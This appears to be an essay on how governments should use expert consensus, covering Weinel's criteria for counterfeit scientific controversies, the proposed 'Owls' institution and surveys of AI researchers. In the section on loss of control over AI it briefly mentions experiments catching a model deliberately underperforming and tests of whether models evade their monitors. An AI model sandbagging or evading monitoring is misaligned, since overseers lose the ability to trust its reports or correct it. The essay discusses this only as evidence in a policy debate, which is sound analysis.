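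The position is called minimal because politicians may go further, as many governments do when they let experts decide which drugs to license. But it requires very little. Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, had argued that a consensus rules out some policies, such as storing nuclear waste in cardboard boxes in the middle of Johannesburg. On the later view, a government could do this if it admitted that the radiation would kill people. The rule protects the public only because politicians don't want to make such admissions. It should therefore work best where journalists ask for reasons and voters can punish politicians for bad ones.

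Weinel wants experts to give a single answer, by majority vote if necessary, with the chair breaking ties. This is a weaker part of the proposal, because a minister who announced "the experts' view" after a six-to-five vote would be following the rule but misleading the public. Weinel does allow experts to submit a split report when they are too uncertain to agree, and would treat it like an uncertain consensus. That exception should probably be the normal practice, since a politician can't honestly describe a disagreement that the committee's procedure has hidden.

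### AZT in South Africa

Weinel developed the minimal default position to deal with a real case from South Africa. The antiretroviral drug AZT reduces the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV will pass the virus to her child. Between October 1998 and August 2000, the government refused to provide it for this purpose, although the country had the largest AIDS epidemic in the world.

At first the governing African National Congress said that AZT cost too much. Then, according to a case study by INGSA (2017), an international network for government science advice, Thabo Mbeki changed the scope of the debate shortly after becoming president. On 28 October 1999 he told the National Council of Provinces, a chamber of parliament, that a large volume of scientific literature alleged that AZT was toxic enough to endanger health. He said it would be irresponsible to ignore these warnings from medical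 researchers, asked the health minister to look into them, and urged members to read the literature on the internet. He also mentioned court cases against the drug in three countries, but that claim seems to have been wrong and he did not repeat it in public speeches.

Weinel found that the vast majority of scientists who knew about antiretrovirals thought the benefits of using them to prevent transmission from mother to child far outweighed the risks. Weinel therefore thinks Mbeki created the scientific controversy that he appeared only to be reporting, and later proposed criteria for recognising such counterfeit controversies.

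President Mbeki seems to have worked hard on the question. In May 2000 he described reading scientific papers with dictionaries around him and phoning the health minister to ask what words meant. Weinel calls this admirable, but argues that nobody can learn from reading alone which papers to trust. Specialists learn that from each other, at conferences and in laboratories, where they find out whose methods are sloppy and which results nobody believes any more. Mbeki lacked the interactional expertise to judge how scientists regarded the papers he had read.

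The dispute mixed two kinds of question that Collins and Evans would separate. How well AZT prevents transmission and how dangerous it is to mother and child are questions for the technical phase. Whether to spend public money on it is a question for the political phase, and answering the technical questions doesn't settle it. The government could legitimately have said that AZT worked and was safe enough, but that it preferred to spend the money on clean water. It could also have charged a fee or postponed the programme until clinics had more staff. It could not legitimately have said that researchers were divided over whether the drug did more good than harm.

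Even the government's first argument, which was about cost, has a technical part. Economists and doctors could have estimated what the programme would cost and how much hospitals would save by treating fewer sick children. If they had agreed that the programme would pay for itself, the government would have needed another reason to refuse.

Weinel cites an estimate that the delay led to about 35,000 avoidable HIV infections among babies between 2000 and 2005. That figure shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the false justification. Just as many babies would have been infected if the government had refused AZT for just as long but been completely honest about its priorities. Under the minimal default position, what Mbeki said about the experts was wrong, but the refusal was permissible. Anyone who thinks the refusal itself was wrong, as most people probably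 do, needs a moral argument about what a state owes to children.

If the government had said openly that its objection was the cost, the outcome might still have been different. The AIDS activists demanding the drug would have been arguing about money and priorities, which any citizen can discuss. Instead they had to argue about toxicology with a president who had a stack of papers. A government is also in a much more uncomfortable position when it admits that it could prevent thousands of infections but has decided to spend the money elsewhere than when it says it is waiting for the science.

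### Who frames the question

In 2003 the journal that had published Collins and Evans's proposal ran strong criticism of it by two prominent scholars of science and politics, Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers.

Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) argued that decisions in a democracy should be public unless someone can justify an exception. She thought the public must be able to challenge how officials frame an issue, because experts left to themselves have often given irrelevant advice on misguided questions. She also thought powerful institutions will keep seeing the world in unjust and unfounded ways unless laypeople are watching them.

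Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, thought that Collins and Evans had misunderstood why people distrust official science. They seemed to assume that institutions lose trust by shutting out people with unrecognised expertise. Wynne thought the problem starts earlier, when institutions decide for the public what an issue is about. An official who asks whether British beef is safe has already assumed that safety is the issue. Some people might care more about how farmers treat cattle, or about who profits from cheap feed, and inviting a few farmers to help answer the official's question would not address those concerns.

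Evans thinks both critics read the two phases as a return to the old division of labour, in which experts supply neutral facts and politicians add the values. He replies that each phase has its own values. Weinel adds that framing belongs to the political phase, where everyone may take part. Narrow technical questions are the only exception. Jasanoff wanted that exception justified, and Weinel's justification is that answering such questions takes tacit knowledge that few people have. Weinel also argues that a theory of expertise can help people without power. The philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte has described how Indigenous groups in North America could use one to contest environmental assessments by experts working for mining and other companies. The groups could insist on assessments from people with the right expertise.

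Weinel thinks that the two sides had no fundamental disagreement and that the critics had mostly overlooked the distinction between the phases. This dismisses the dispute too quickly. Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), but five years later Wynne (2008) was still complaining that they misunderstood his work.

The reply deals fairly well with the charge about facts and values. Experts who claim to deliver neutral facts are answerable only for mistakes. If experts claim only to be following certain values, the public can ask whether they followed them and whether those values were right for the job. In practice, though, the two arrangements look much alike, because a minister still receives an answer from the experts and then decides what to do about it. This may be one reason the critics were not reassured.

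Framing is harder to deal with, partly because it continues after the experts have begun work. *Science-based policymaking* (Kurtulmus 2026) gives the example of a government that has promised to close any factory that harms public health, and asks scientists about a gas from one factory. The scientists might count only physical illness, although there is good evidence that the gas damages mental well-being. Or they might report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1% of the population, when this one harms slightly fewer. In both cases the factory stays open, and the scientists may have been honest.

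Because the phases run in parallel, scientists who notice such a choice can go back to the government and ask what it meant by health. But many of these choices are conventions of a discipline, and its members have stopped noticing them. Often only an outsider will ask why a study left something out. This is a good reason to let outsiders watch the technical phase closely, as Jasanoff wanted. Collins and Evans could accept this argument and keep most of their position, since people can question how experts define harm without voting on how much harm there is.

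Politicians can also frame a question badly. Mbeki presented the issue as whether AZT was toxic. For a pregnant woman with HIV, the useful question was whether taking it was more dangerous to her and her child than not taking it. An honest expert could have said the drug had toxic effects, and the government could have quoted that accurately and still misled the public. The minimal default position forbids misdescribing the experts' answer but has no rule against asking them the wrong question.

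The technical and political phases are also less separate in the AZT case than they seem. The experts' consensus that the benefits outweighed the risks already involved a value judgment, because it weighed a drug's side effects against a child's infection. Letting the experts make that judgment did little harm, since hardly anyone would weigh the two differently enough to reverse the conclusion. Where people's priorities differ more, experts should report the benefits and risks separately and leave the comparison to the political phase.

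### "Scientists advise, politicians decide"

British scientists often repeated this slogan during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers said they were following the science. Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, broadly accept it. They separate the empirical question of what each policy would do to people's health, income and other parts of their well-being from the question of how much each of these matters. That is closer to the old division between facts and values than Evans would like, but it shows clearly how the slogan can fail in practice.

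Separating the technical phase from the political phase fails if the advisers study only one kind of effect. A recommendation from health experts then suits only someone who cares only about health. Politicians can't correct this by choosing between the policies that health experts and economists prefer, because health and the economy affect each other. Frightened people spend less, and poor people go to work when they are ill, so both policies may look bad once the effects are considered together. Bradley and Roussos want scientists to assess the effects jointly before politicians weigh them. They also found no sign that British ministers had told their advisers how to weigh the disadvantages of closing schools, even though the advisers had made a recommendation about it. Either nobody had weighed those disadvantages or the scientists had done it themselves.

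Kurtulmus proposes a test of whether politicians are deciding. If the government's preferences changed and the advisers' stayed the same, the policy should change in a wide range of cases. Advisers can cause this test to be failed without saying anything false. Suppose a city is choosing between parks and bike lanes, which would improve health equally. Parks would also do more for the local economy, and bike lanes more for the environment, but the city government knows neither fact. Advisers who favour bike lanes can report the health and environmental benefits and leave out the economic ones. They would then have chosen the policy without breaking the main rule for advisers, because they exaggerated nothing.

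Collins, Weinel and Evans propose a partial remedy in *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*. They want people to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and to publicise the questions and answers as widely as possible, before anyone makes the decision. If the city did this, a shopkeeper might ask what the parks would do for trade, though the remedy still depends on somebody thinking of the question.

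Another of Kurtulmus's examples gives some support to keeping the phases apart. The citizens of a coastal city want to be moderately cautious about rising seas. Climate scientists put the chance of damaging flooding at 15%, and raise it by a fifth to 18% out of caution. Economists expect such flooding to cost $125 million, and raise that by a fifth to $150 million for the same reason. The city multiplies the two adjusted figures and gets an expected loss of $27 million, compared with less than $19 million from the unadjusted ones. Each group was as cautious as the citizens wanted, but their adjustments compounded and made the final estimate more than 40% too high.

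Kurtulmus concludes that advisory bodies should manage the values in the whole body of evidence, because individual scientists can't see how their work will combine with other people's. A simpler solution in this example is for both groups to report their best estimates and ranges and let the city add its caution once, at the end. That won't work for values that are harder to remove, such as those in a decision about what counts as damage. For those, somebody needs to look at the evidence as a whole.

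Governments can steer advice by choosing which questions to ask and whom to ask. Kurtulmus observes that both methods work even if the public can see the entire process. In May 2000 Mbeki set up an advisory panel on AIDS with 33 members. A leading South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of them were dissidents, who denied that HIV causes AIDS or that antiretrovirals do any good, and that these were nearly all the dissidents there were. The rest were a small sample of the scientists who disagreed with them. Even an accurate summary of the panel's opinions would have shown experts about evenly divided.

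## The Owls: a body that reports the state of agreement

Mbeki's panel gave a misleading picture of expert opinion because the president chose who sat on it. To prevent this, Collins and Evans propose a separate institution, the Owls, which would find out what the relevant experts agree on, and how strongly, before politicians act. The Owls would not recommend policies or decide which experts are right. In South Africa, they would have reported that nearly all specialists thought AZT's benefits outweighed its risks.

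The Owls would have two kinds of member, as Bushanska describes them. Some would be natural scientists who understand what sociologists have found out about how science works in practice. The others would be social scientists who accept those findings and still choose to value science. An owl can turn its head to look behind it, and the members should be able to do something similar. They should see a dispute as the participants do, as an attempt to find the truth, and also as a sociologist does, as a group of people with reputations and loyalties who are slowly coming to agree. (Collins and Evans have other birds too. According to Shields, in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?*, they borrowed the analogy from the physicist Richard Feynman. Their eagles are scientists, their hawks are scientific fundamentalists, and their vultures are philosophers who act as apologists for science.)

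### Why sociologists

A government would normally find out what scientists think by asking them, for instance through a national academy. Collins and Evans object, in passages that Caudill quotes, that the strength of a consensus is a social fact, not a natural one. Learning to study what a drug does to the body doesn't teach pharmacologists how to find out what other pharmacologists believe. Scientists may also misjudge the consensus because they "believe in their work and champion it fiercely". A scientist who stopped taking the other side of a dispute seriously years ago can honestly report that nobody serious disagrees.

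Collins and Evans also say that agreement comes in grades. A sociologist who has followed a dispute for years will have seen many grades between proven and unproven, while people who expect evidence to settle every question tend to use only those two. Specialists may agree that an effect is real but not on what causes it, or most of them may accept a result that only two laboratories have checked. A minister should treat these cases differently.

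So far, this doesn't quite show that the job needs sociologists of science, because pollsters also study what groups of people believe. But a pollster has to know whom to ask and what the answers mean, and learning this can take years in a technical field.

*Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (Weinel 2008) gives a good example, drawn from Collins's research among gravitational-wave physicists. In 1992 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, was lobbying members of the US Congress not to fund LIGO, an observatory that would use lasers to detect gravitational waves and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber said that the much cheaper bar detectors he had invented in the 1960s were just as sensitive. A member of Congress who looked at the literature would have found a 1984 paper with Weber's calculations and a 1989 paper reporting that bar detectors in Maryland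 and Italy had both picked up signals that coincided with a supernova. They would have found only one refutation, which the physicist Leonid Grischuk published in 1992.

Almost everyone in the field had decided during the 1980s that Weber was wrong, but this still looked like a live dispute, and perhaps one he was winning. Physicists had argued it out at conferences and hadn't bothered to publish, since nothing practical depended on it. They already believed everything in Grischuk's paper, whose purpose was to give LIGO's supporters something to show Congress.

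Someone who had spent years among these physicists could have explained all this in an afternoon. The physicists could have explained it too, but their community wanted the observatory built, so Congress had reason to discount their word. An observer with no stake in it would have been more credible.

### Reporting agreement is a separate job

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the work of informing AI policy into evidence generation (doing research), evidence synthesis and consensus formation. Synthesis means gathering and weighing that research, and Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available. Consensus formation is a process meant to bring experts to agreement. Bommasani found no established process of that kind for AI policy and wanted NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to start one.

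This list includes the Owls' job, consensus reporting, only as part of other tasks. Bommasani notes that the Safety Report's task includes identifying where scientists already agree, and suggests that NeurIPS should survey researchers' opinions. Consensus reporting should be listed separately, because people who do the other tasks well can still misreport the consensus.

Suppose Congress had commissioned all three in 1992. People doing a synthesis would have read the papers for and against Weber. Good ones might have found the flaw in his calculations, but they would have missed the arguments made at conferences, which nobody had written down. People trying to form a consensus would have put Weber in a room with his critics and asked for a joint statement. Since Weber had held out for years, they would probably have got no statement, or one vague enough for everyone to sign. People reporting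 the consensus would have said that almost all the specialists had rejected the claim years ago, and that Weber had not given up.

Consensus formation can also hide the disagreements that matter most. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reaches its conclusions by repeated discussion, without voting. Bommasani describes the criticism that this process favors expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because the participants can agree on those, and may leave out or play down more extreme possibilities. In AI, he adds, experts disagree most about extreme risks. A body that has to reach agreement to succeed will be tempted to say little about them. A body that only reports how far experts agree can do its job by saying that they are split.

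Reporting a consensus can also influence it. A young researcher who reads that nine-tenths of the field holds some view may decide that dissenting isn't worth the trouble, though the Owls would have no reason to want that result.

Synthesis and reporting can also give different answers to the same question, because experts are sometimes slow to accept strong evidence and sometimes agree on the basis of very little. Shalizi, who is otherwise critical of Collins and Evans, suggests pairing every report from the US National Academy with one from the Owls on whether any apparent controversy is worth taking seriously. A minister with both could see whether experts were more confident than their evidence warranted.

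### Four criteria for a genuine controversy

Years of familiarity with a field are hard to check from outside, so Weinel wanted something more explicit. Suppose someone becomes convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin, and sends out a press release. Newspapers report it, kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and campaigners demand a ban. Cancer researchers deny the link, but the dispute continues. Weinel thinks the government should not ban kiwis or even appoint a commission. If it did, anybody could start a scientific controversy at public expense.

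Weinel uses the example to draw out four criteria that a genuine controversy has to meet:

1. **Continuity with science.** The people making the claim must be trying to keep as much of existing science as they can, even if they want to overturn part of it. In 2000, according to press reports, South Africa's health minister circulated a book chapter which said that the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA had created HIV. That claim fails.
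2. **Expertise.** The claimant must know the field, whether from training, from long contact with specialists or from long practical experience. Mbeki, who had mostly just read about AZT, fails.
3. **Supporting research.** Somebody must have done systematic work, such as experiments, theory or careful observation, that supports the claim.
4. **Live disagreement.** The relevant experts must still be arguing about it. Weber fails here, despite having both expertise and publications.

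A controversy that fails any one of these is counterfeit, and Weinel thinks policymakers should ignore it.

The British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is the case that fails on supporting research. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield told a press conference that the vaccine might cause autism. Wakefield and colleagues had just published a study of 12 children, and the parents of eight of them said that behavioural changes began within two weeks of vaccination. Wakefield had relevant expertise and the paper appeared in a leading journal, but it didn't support his claim, and it stated that it had not proved an association. Weinel could reach this verdict without knowing Wakefield's motives, which is an advantage because outsiders are usually bad at guessing motives.

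The criteria have some weaknesses. All of Weinel's cases are extreme ones examined in hindsight, and Weinel accepts that borderline cases may be impossible to decide. The criteria also give a yes or no answer, while the Owls are supposed to report grades of agreement. Finally, the criteria can only help detect invented disagreements. A government can also invent an agreement by announcing that no serious scientist holds a view that many scientists hold.

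The expertise criterion also needs a small change. Weinel applies it to the person who started the controversy, but if a president with no training repeats a claim that qualified researchers are arguing about, the controversy is still genuine. Caudill quotes a later version that requires expertise from anyone who challenges a consensus. That is closer, but the test should probably be whether any qualified person defends the claim.

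### Fringe science

Some claims are harder to sort because the people making them have expertise, do calculations and publish papers. In 2016 physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves. At least two papers offering alternative accounts soon appeared on a preprint server for unconventional physics. If these accounts were right, funders had wasted roughly a billion dollars.

Physicists mostly ignore such papers. When Collins asked some of them why they had ignored one, they said, for instance, that they had never heard of the author or the journal, or that the style was wrong. A newcomer to the field can't reliably make these judgements, let alone an official. In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) therefore looked for differences in how the fringe and mainstream communities work. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe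 physics and went to three of their conferences. Collins and Evans base their remark that fringe scientists prize originality far above a shared framework on this research. Thomas Kuhn called the pull between originality and a shared framework the "essential tension" in science, and mainstream physicists give the framework much more weight than fringe physicists do.

Collins and colleagues call the area between the mainstream and the fringe marshy ground. For long periods, most physicists didn't regard the foundations of quantum theory as respectable physics, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. Research on these foundations later proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography. The Owls could have accurately reported at the time that most physicists ignored the subject, but a funder who stopped paying for it for that reason would have made a serious mistake.

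### Applying the criteria to loss of control

Nobody seems to have applied Weinel's criteria to the dispute over whether advanced AI could escape human control. In Weinel's cases somebody challenges an established consensus. This dispute has no such consensus, so a fair analyst would have to apply the criteria to both sides, including the people who say that loss of control is implausible.

Both the worried researchers and the sceptics pass the test of continuity with science. The worried researchers start from claims that most of their colleagues accept, such as that developers can't fully predict how a model will behave outside its training conditions. The sceptics also argue from what researchers know about how these systems work and where they fail. A prediction that AI will acquire unlimited powers by some unspecified means would be less likely to pass.

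**Expertise.** Both sides meet this criterion too. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others. A later report by Bengio and colleagues describes experts who find the most extreme outcomes implausible. But neither group's expertise covers the whole question, since training in machine learning doesn't prepare people to judge how much critical work companies will hand over to AI systems.

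**Supporting research.** This criterion is the hardest to apply because, as the MMR case shows, an analyst must check both that research exists and that it supports the claim being made. An experiment that catches a model scoring low on purpose supports the claim that this model did so in this setting. It gives some support to the claim that control *could* fail, but it doesn't show that control *will* fail or that everyone would die as a result. A campaigner who told a minister that it did would be claiming more than the research supports, as Wakefield did.

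Weinel counts theory as research, so arguments about more capable future systems also qualify, provided other experts can examine and criticise them. Sceptics have to meet the same standard. A test showing that today's models can't evade their monitors is much weaker evidence about the models of five years from now. So the claim that loss of control is possible meets the standard, but confident claims that it is coming or that it can't happen probably go beyond the research behind them.

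**Live disagreement.** The dispute clearly meets this condition if one counts everybody who works on AI. But the 2025 survey on existential risk suggested that some of the visible disagreement may come from people who have never looked closely at the arguments. The Owls would need to find out whether specialists who have looked closely are still divided. They also shouldn't count silence as rejection. An AI researcher who ignores loss of control may never have considered it, whereas gravitational-wave physicists stopped discussing Weber's claim after they had argued about it and reached a conclusion.

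On this analysis the controversy is genuine, so an official may neither dismiss the worry as fringe nor say that scientists have established the danger. This is less guidance than most officials would want, and Weinel is clear that a layperson can't use the criteria to decide which side of a genuine controversy to believe. The Owls would probably be more useful on narrower claims, where the larger argument may obscure some agreement among specialists.

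The marks of fringe science are less useful in AI than in physics. Bommasani observes that AI researchers give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than work that reports new findings. Because mainstream AI research already favours originality, an unusual taste for it won't easily distinguish the fringe. Research on loss of control may be closer to the marshy ground, where the Owls should be slow to call anything settled.

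### Choosing and checking the Owls

Whoever appoints the Owls could influence what they report, much as Mbeki influenced his panel. Shields complains that the institution is open to only two occupations and seems elitist. The restriction is defensible if the Owls only describe other people's expertise rather than replace it. They would still have to recognise experts without certificates, such as the Cumbrian farmers, whom a search of university departments would miss.

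A more serious problem is that Collins and Evans distrust much of the profession from which the Owls would come. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) write that colleagues in science studies, led by Jasanoff and Wynne, supported parents who believed the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism, and that these colleagues never retracted their support. Epidemiologists knew that autism had not detectably increased in countries that adopted the vaccine.

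This is one side's account of an old quarrel, and it relies largely on the memories and notes of people who took part. According to Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, Wynne said that the parents were asking "relevant questions". Someone can believe that and still report accurately that epidemiologists agreed the vaccine was safe. But if Collins and Evans are right about their colleagues, a government that filled the Owls with a representative sample of science-studies scholars might not get the kind of body the two have in mind.

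They try to prevent this by requiring the social scientists to accept elective modernism, the founders' own philosophy. That requirement would probably exclude critics like Jasanoff, who are good at noticing what an official question leaves out. It might be better to select people for a record of describing disputes in terms both sides accept. The Owls could also publish whom they counted as experts and why, and ask those experts, including dissenters, whether the report describes their views correctly.

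### Whether sociologists can judge a technical field

Shalizi doubts that anyone can cleanly separate reporting on a controversy from evaluating the science, and this seems right. To say that two researchers disagree, the Owls must know that both researchers are talking about the same thing, and in AI they often may not be. One may be talking about whether a system could resist being switched off, and the other about whether it could take over the world. The criterion of supporting research is even harder to apply, because somebody has to read the research and judge what it supports.

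Collins and Evans would reply that interactional expertise is enough, and Collins's success in answering physicists' questions is some evidence that a sociologist can acquire it. But Collins had studied a small, fairly stable field for decades. AI research is much larger and changes every few months, so few sociologists could follow all of it well enough. In practice the Owls would have to rely heavily on their natural scientists, some of whom would be promoting their own work. The Owls could reduce this problem by excluding members from disputes in which they had taken a side.

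Shalizi also asks why anyone should trust sociologists if they are right that social pressures shape what scientists conclude, since sociologists face social pressures too. The best answer is that outsiders can check the Owls' findings fairly easily. If the Owls report that most specialists reject a claim, a journalist can phone twenty of them and ask, which is much easier than repeating their experiments.

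Shalizi also complains that Collins and Evans often present claims as discoveries of science studies when other scholars, including philosophers and historians of science, vigorously dispute them. This complaint is harder to answer, since it means they misreport the state of agreement in their own field. They might not do the same in physics, where they have less at stake, but it suggests that the Owls should never report on sociology and that their reports on everything else need outside reviewers.

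### A minority that turns out to be right

Shields points out that a consensus doesn't guarantee truth. Weinel agrees, and says that even the kiwi claim might turn out to be correct, but replies that the criteria apply only to the use of science in policy. Calling the MMR controversy counterfeit meant that Britain shouldn't change its vaccination programme. Scientists were still free to investigate the link, and Weinel would have supported more research on it.

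Governments also fund research, which weakens this reply. Weinel leaves funding decisions to the funding institutions, but Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo offer their marks of fringe science partly to help funders decide what to ignore. If funders use them that way, a verdict meant for policy will also affect which ideas scientists can afford to test. The Owls could limit the damage by telling funders how strongly experts reject an idea and whether those experts have tested it or merely ignored it. Such a report would have made Bohm's critics look less impressive.

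The grade of agreement matters even more when the possible harm is very large. If a tenth of the relevant specialists thought a new bridge would collapse, a sensible mayor would not open it, even if the other nine-tenths disagreed. A report on loss of control over AI that gave only the majority opinion would be accurate but nearly useless. It should also include the minority's size and views, and the evidence that would change minds on each side.

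### Five tests

Several organisations now advise governments on AI, and one can compare them with the Owls by asking five questions. The questions test only how closely a body resembles the Owls, so a body could fail most of them and still give good advice.

1. **Does it report agreement?** The body should say what the relevant experts believe, in addition to what the evidence shows. A summary of published research doesn't pass on its own, as Weber's case shows.
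2. **Does it grade the strength of agreement?** "Experts disagree" is too coarse. A reader should be able to tell an even split from a majority with a few dissenters.
3. **Does it include people trained to study expert communities?** They might be sociologists, or scientists who have learned how agreement forms and can recognise when it is only apparent. Having many eminent AI researchers isn't enough.
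4. **Does it stand apart from decision-makers?** Britain's main scientific advisory group on Covid-19 is a warning here. *Bespoke science*, an article about advisory committees in the pandemic, notes that staff from the prime minister's office regularly attended its meetings from February 2020. Even if they never interfered, outsiders had reason to wonder whether the advice was fitted to what the government already wanted.
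5. **Must politicians acknowledge its findings?** Collins and Evans want governments to establish the degree and content of any consensus before they make policy, and to be open about overruling a strong one. A body passes if a law or a firm convention makes the government respond in public. It fails if ministers can leave the report unread.

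## How agreement among AI experts is measured

Anyone reporting how far AI experts agree must first decide what counts as agreement. People use "consensus" to mean that most experts give the same answer to a question, that the evidence has led experts to the same answer, or that experts have signed the same text. A minister who hears that experts agree will probably assume that the evidence persuaded them, but neither a survey nor an open letter can show that on its own.

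### Signatures and answers

Open letters are the easiest to misread. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence calling for reducing that risk to be a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both sign.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their published comments give different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Laura Weidinger argued that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be intentional about how they introduce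 it. An official cannot learn from these two comments how likely a catastrophe is, or from the number of signatures how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

The signatories also endorsed a policy, which belongs to the political phase. Similarly, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Ministers may want to know this, but researchers could agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether to slow development, because some care more than others about the benefits of faster progress.

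A signed text can hide disagreement. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller recounts the drafting of a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed sharply about safe doses but presented themselves as agreeing, because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Miller holds that a group can jointly accept a claim that some of its members don't believe. The Owls would have had to report both what the geneticists signed and what they thought.

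Surveys avoid this problem, since respondents usually answer alone and in private, but respondents can give the same answer for different reasons. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller describes Steve Fuller's distinction between essential consensus, where a group reaches a decision using shared standards of evidence, and accidental consensus, where people hold the same belief for their own separate reasons. Fuller's standard example of the second is a randomly chosen group answering a survey. They may understand the question differently, and a pollster can change how much agreement there seems to be by rewording the question.

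Philosophers also disagree about how much dissent a consensus allows. Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement within the community of experts. Miller replies that any large community will have a few dissenters, and that scientists clearly have a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few of them deny it. Miller requires only that the field base its research and teaching on the claim and that dissenters be marginal. Miller's standard is more useful to the Owls, who could almost never report a consensus under Tucker's.

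### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller argues that a consensus gives outsiders a reason to believe a claim when knowledge is the best explanation of why the experts agree. That is likely when three conditions hold, each of them a matter of degree:

- **Social calibration.** The experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion.
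- **Social diversity.** People with different interests and backgrounds share the conclusion.

Suppose all the experts agreed that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that studies of populations, animals and cells all supported them, but that tobacco companies had paid for every study. The agreement would look convincing to anyone who didn't know about the funding. It would fail only the condition of social diversity.

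Jacob Stegenga thinks that experts don't need to meet that condition. If they consider all the available evidence and assess it rigorously by several standards, their conclusion should be sound whoever they are, and too much diversity can make it harder to hold everyone to those standards. Tucker, by contrast, relies on social facts alone. If a large group agrees without coercion, and no shared interest or bias could explain the agreement, its members probably agree because they know something. Miriam Solomon and Miller object that varied people can also agree by accident. For example, the leaders of the world's orthodox religions agree on little, but they all reject homosexuality, and this coincidence is not evidence that they are right.

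Another objection, which Gasparri makes against both Miller and Tucker, is that a list of signs leaves out how experts come to agree by learning to trust one another and combining their beliefs. Helen Longino instead judges a consensus by the process that produced it. She requires that researchers have public places to criticise one another, respond to criticism, share standards, and let competence alone decide who takes part. These criteria are close to the norms that Collins and Evans value and have a similar weakness. Alvin Goldman points out that, on a permissive reading, creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals would meet them.

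Miller's conditions probably suit the Owls best. Tucker's can be applied without technical understanding, but they would not reveal when a field had agreed on thin evidence. Stegenga's would require the Owls to do much of the scientists' work. Miller's would mainly require the Owls to find out whether experts mean the same thing, what kinds of evidence they cite, and who pays them. Elective modernists want governments to hear experts even when these conditions fail, but an official who knew which had failed could judge how much to rely on the answer.

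### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports both the evidence for a finding and the level of agreement about it. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. It uses the two ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When it can quantify uncertainty, it uses words with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%.

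Bommasani says these terms let authors who can't agree say so instead of forcing a consensus. The reports may also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

Agreement and evidence are rated separately because different problems call for different responses. High agreement on limited evidence may mean that experts share an assumption nobody has tested, so a government might pay for research. If agreement is low although the evidence is robust, more studies may not help, and someone should find out why experts read the same results differently. A single rating of "medium confidence" would hide the difference between these cases. A fair rating for loss of control over AI would probably be low agreement and limited evidence, at least for systems much more capable than today's.

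This scale is the best existing model for grading agreement, but the climate panel has scientists judge the agreement in their own field, which Collins and Evans think scientists often misjudge. The Owls could keep the scale and have someone else judge the agreement.

### The surveys of AI authors

The longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers' views is by AI Impacts, a research group, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 15% of those contacted replied, or 2,778 people. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That makes a skewed sample less likely, but within each group, people with strong opinions about the future of AI may still have been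 more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

The answers are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much wording matters. Participants gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Respondents probably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and Miller's condition of social calibration is meant to detect such differences.

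Wording affected the answers about extinction too. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Across the differently worded questions, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Whether someone can truthfully say that most AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more therefore depends on which question they cite.

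The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. People at a public event at Harvard answered a version of the same question, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to come, were not a sample of AI researchers, and answered more than two years later, when AI was far more capable. A survey that recruits experts from attendees of meetings on AI risk could have a similar self-selection problem.

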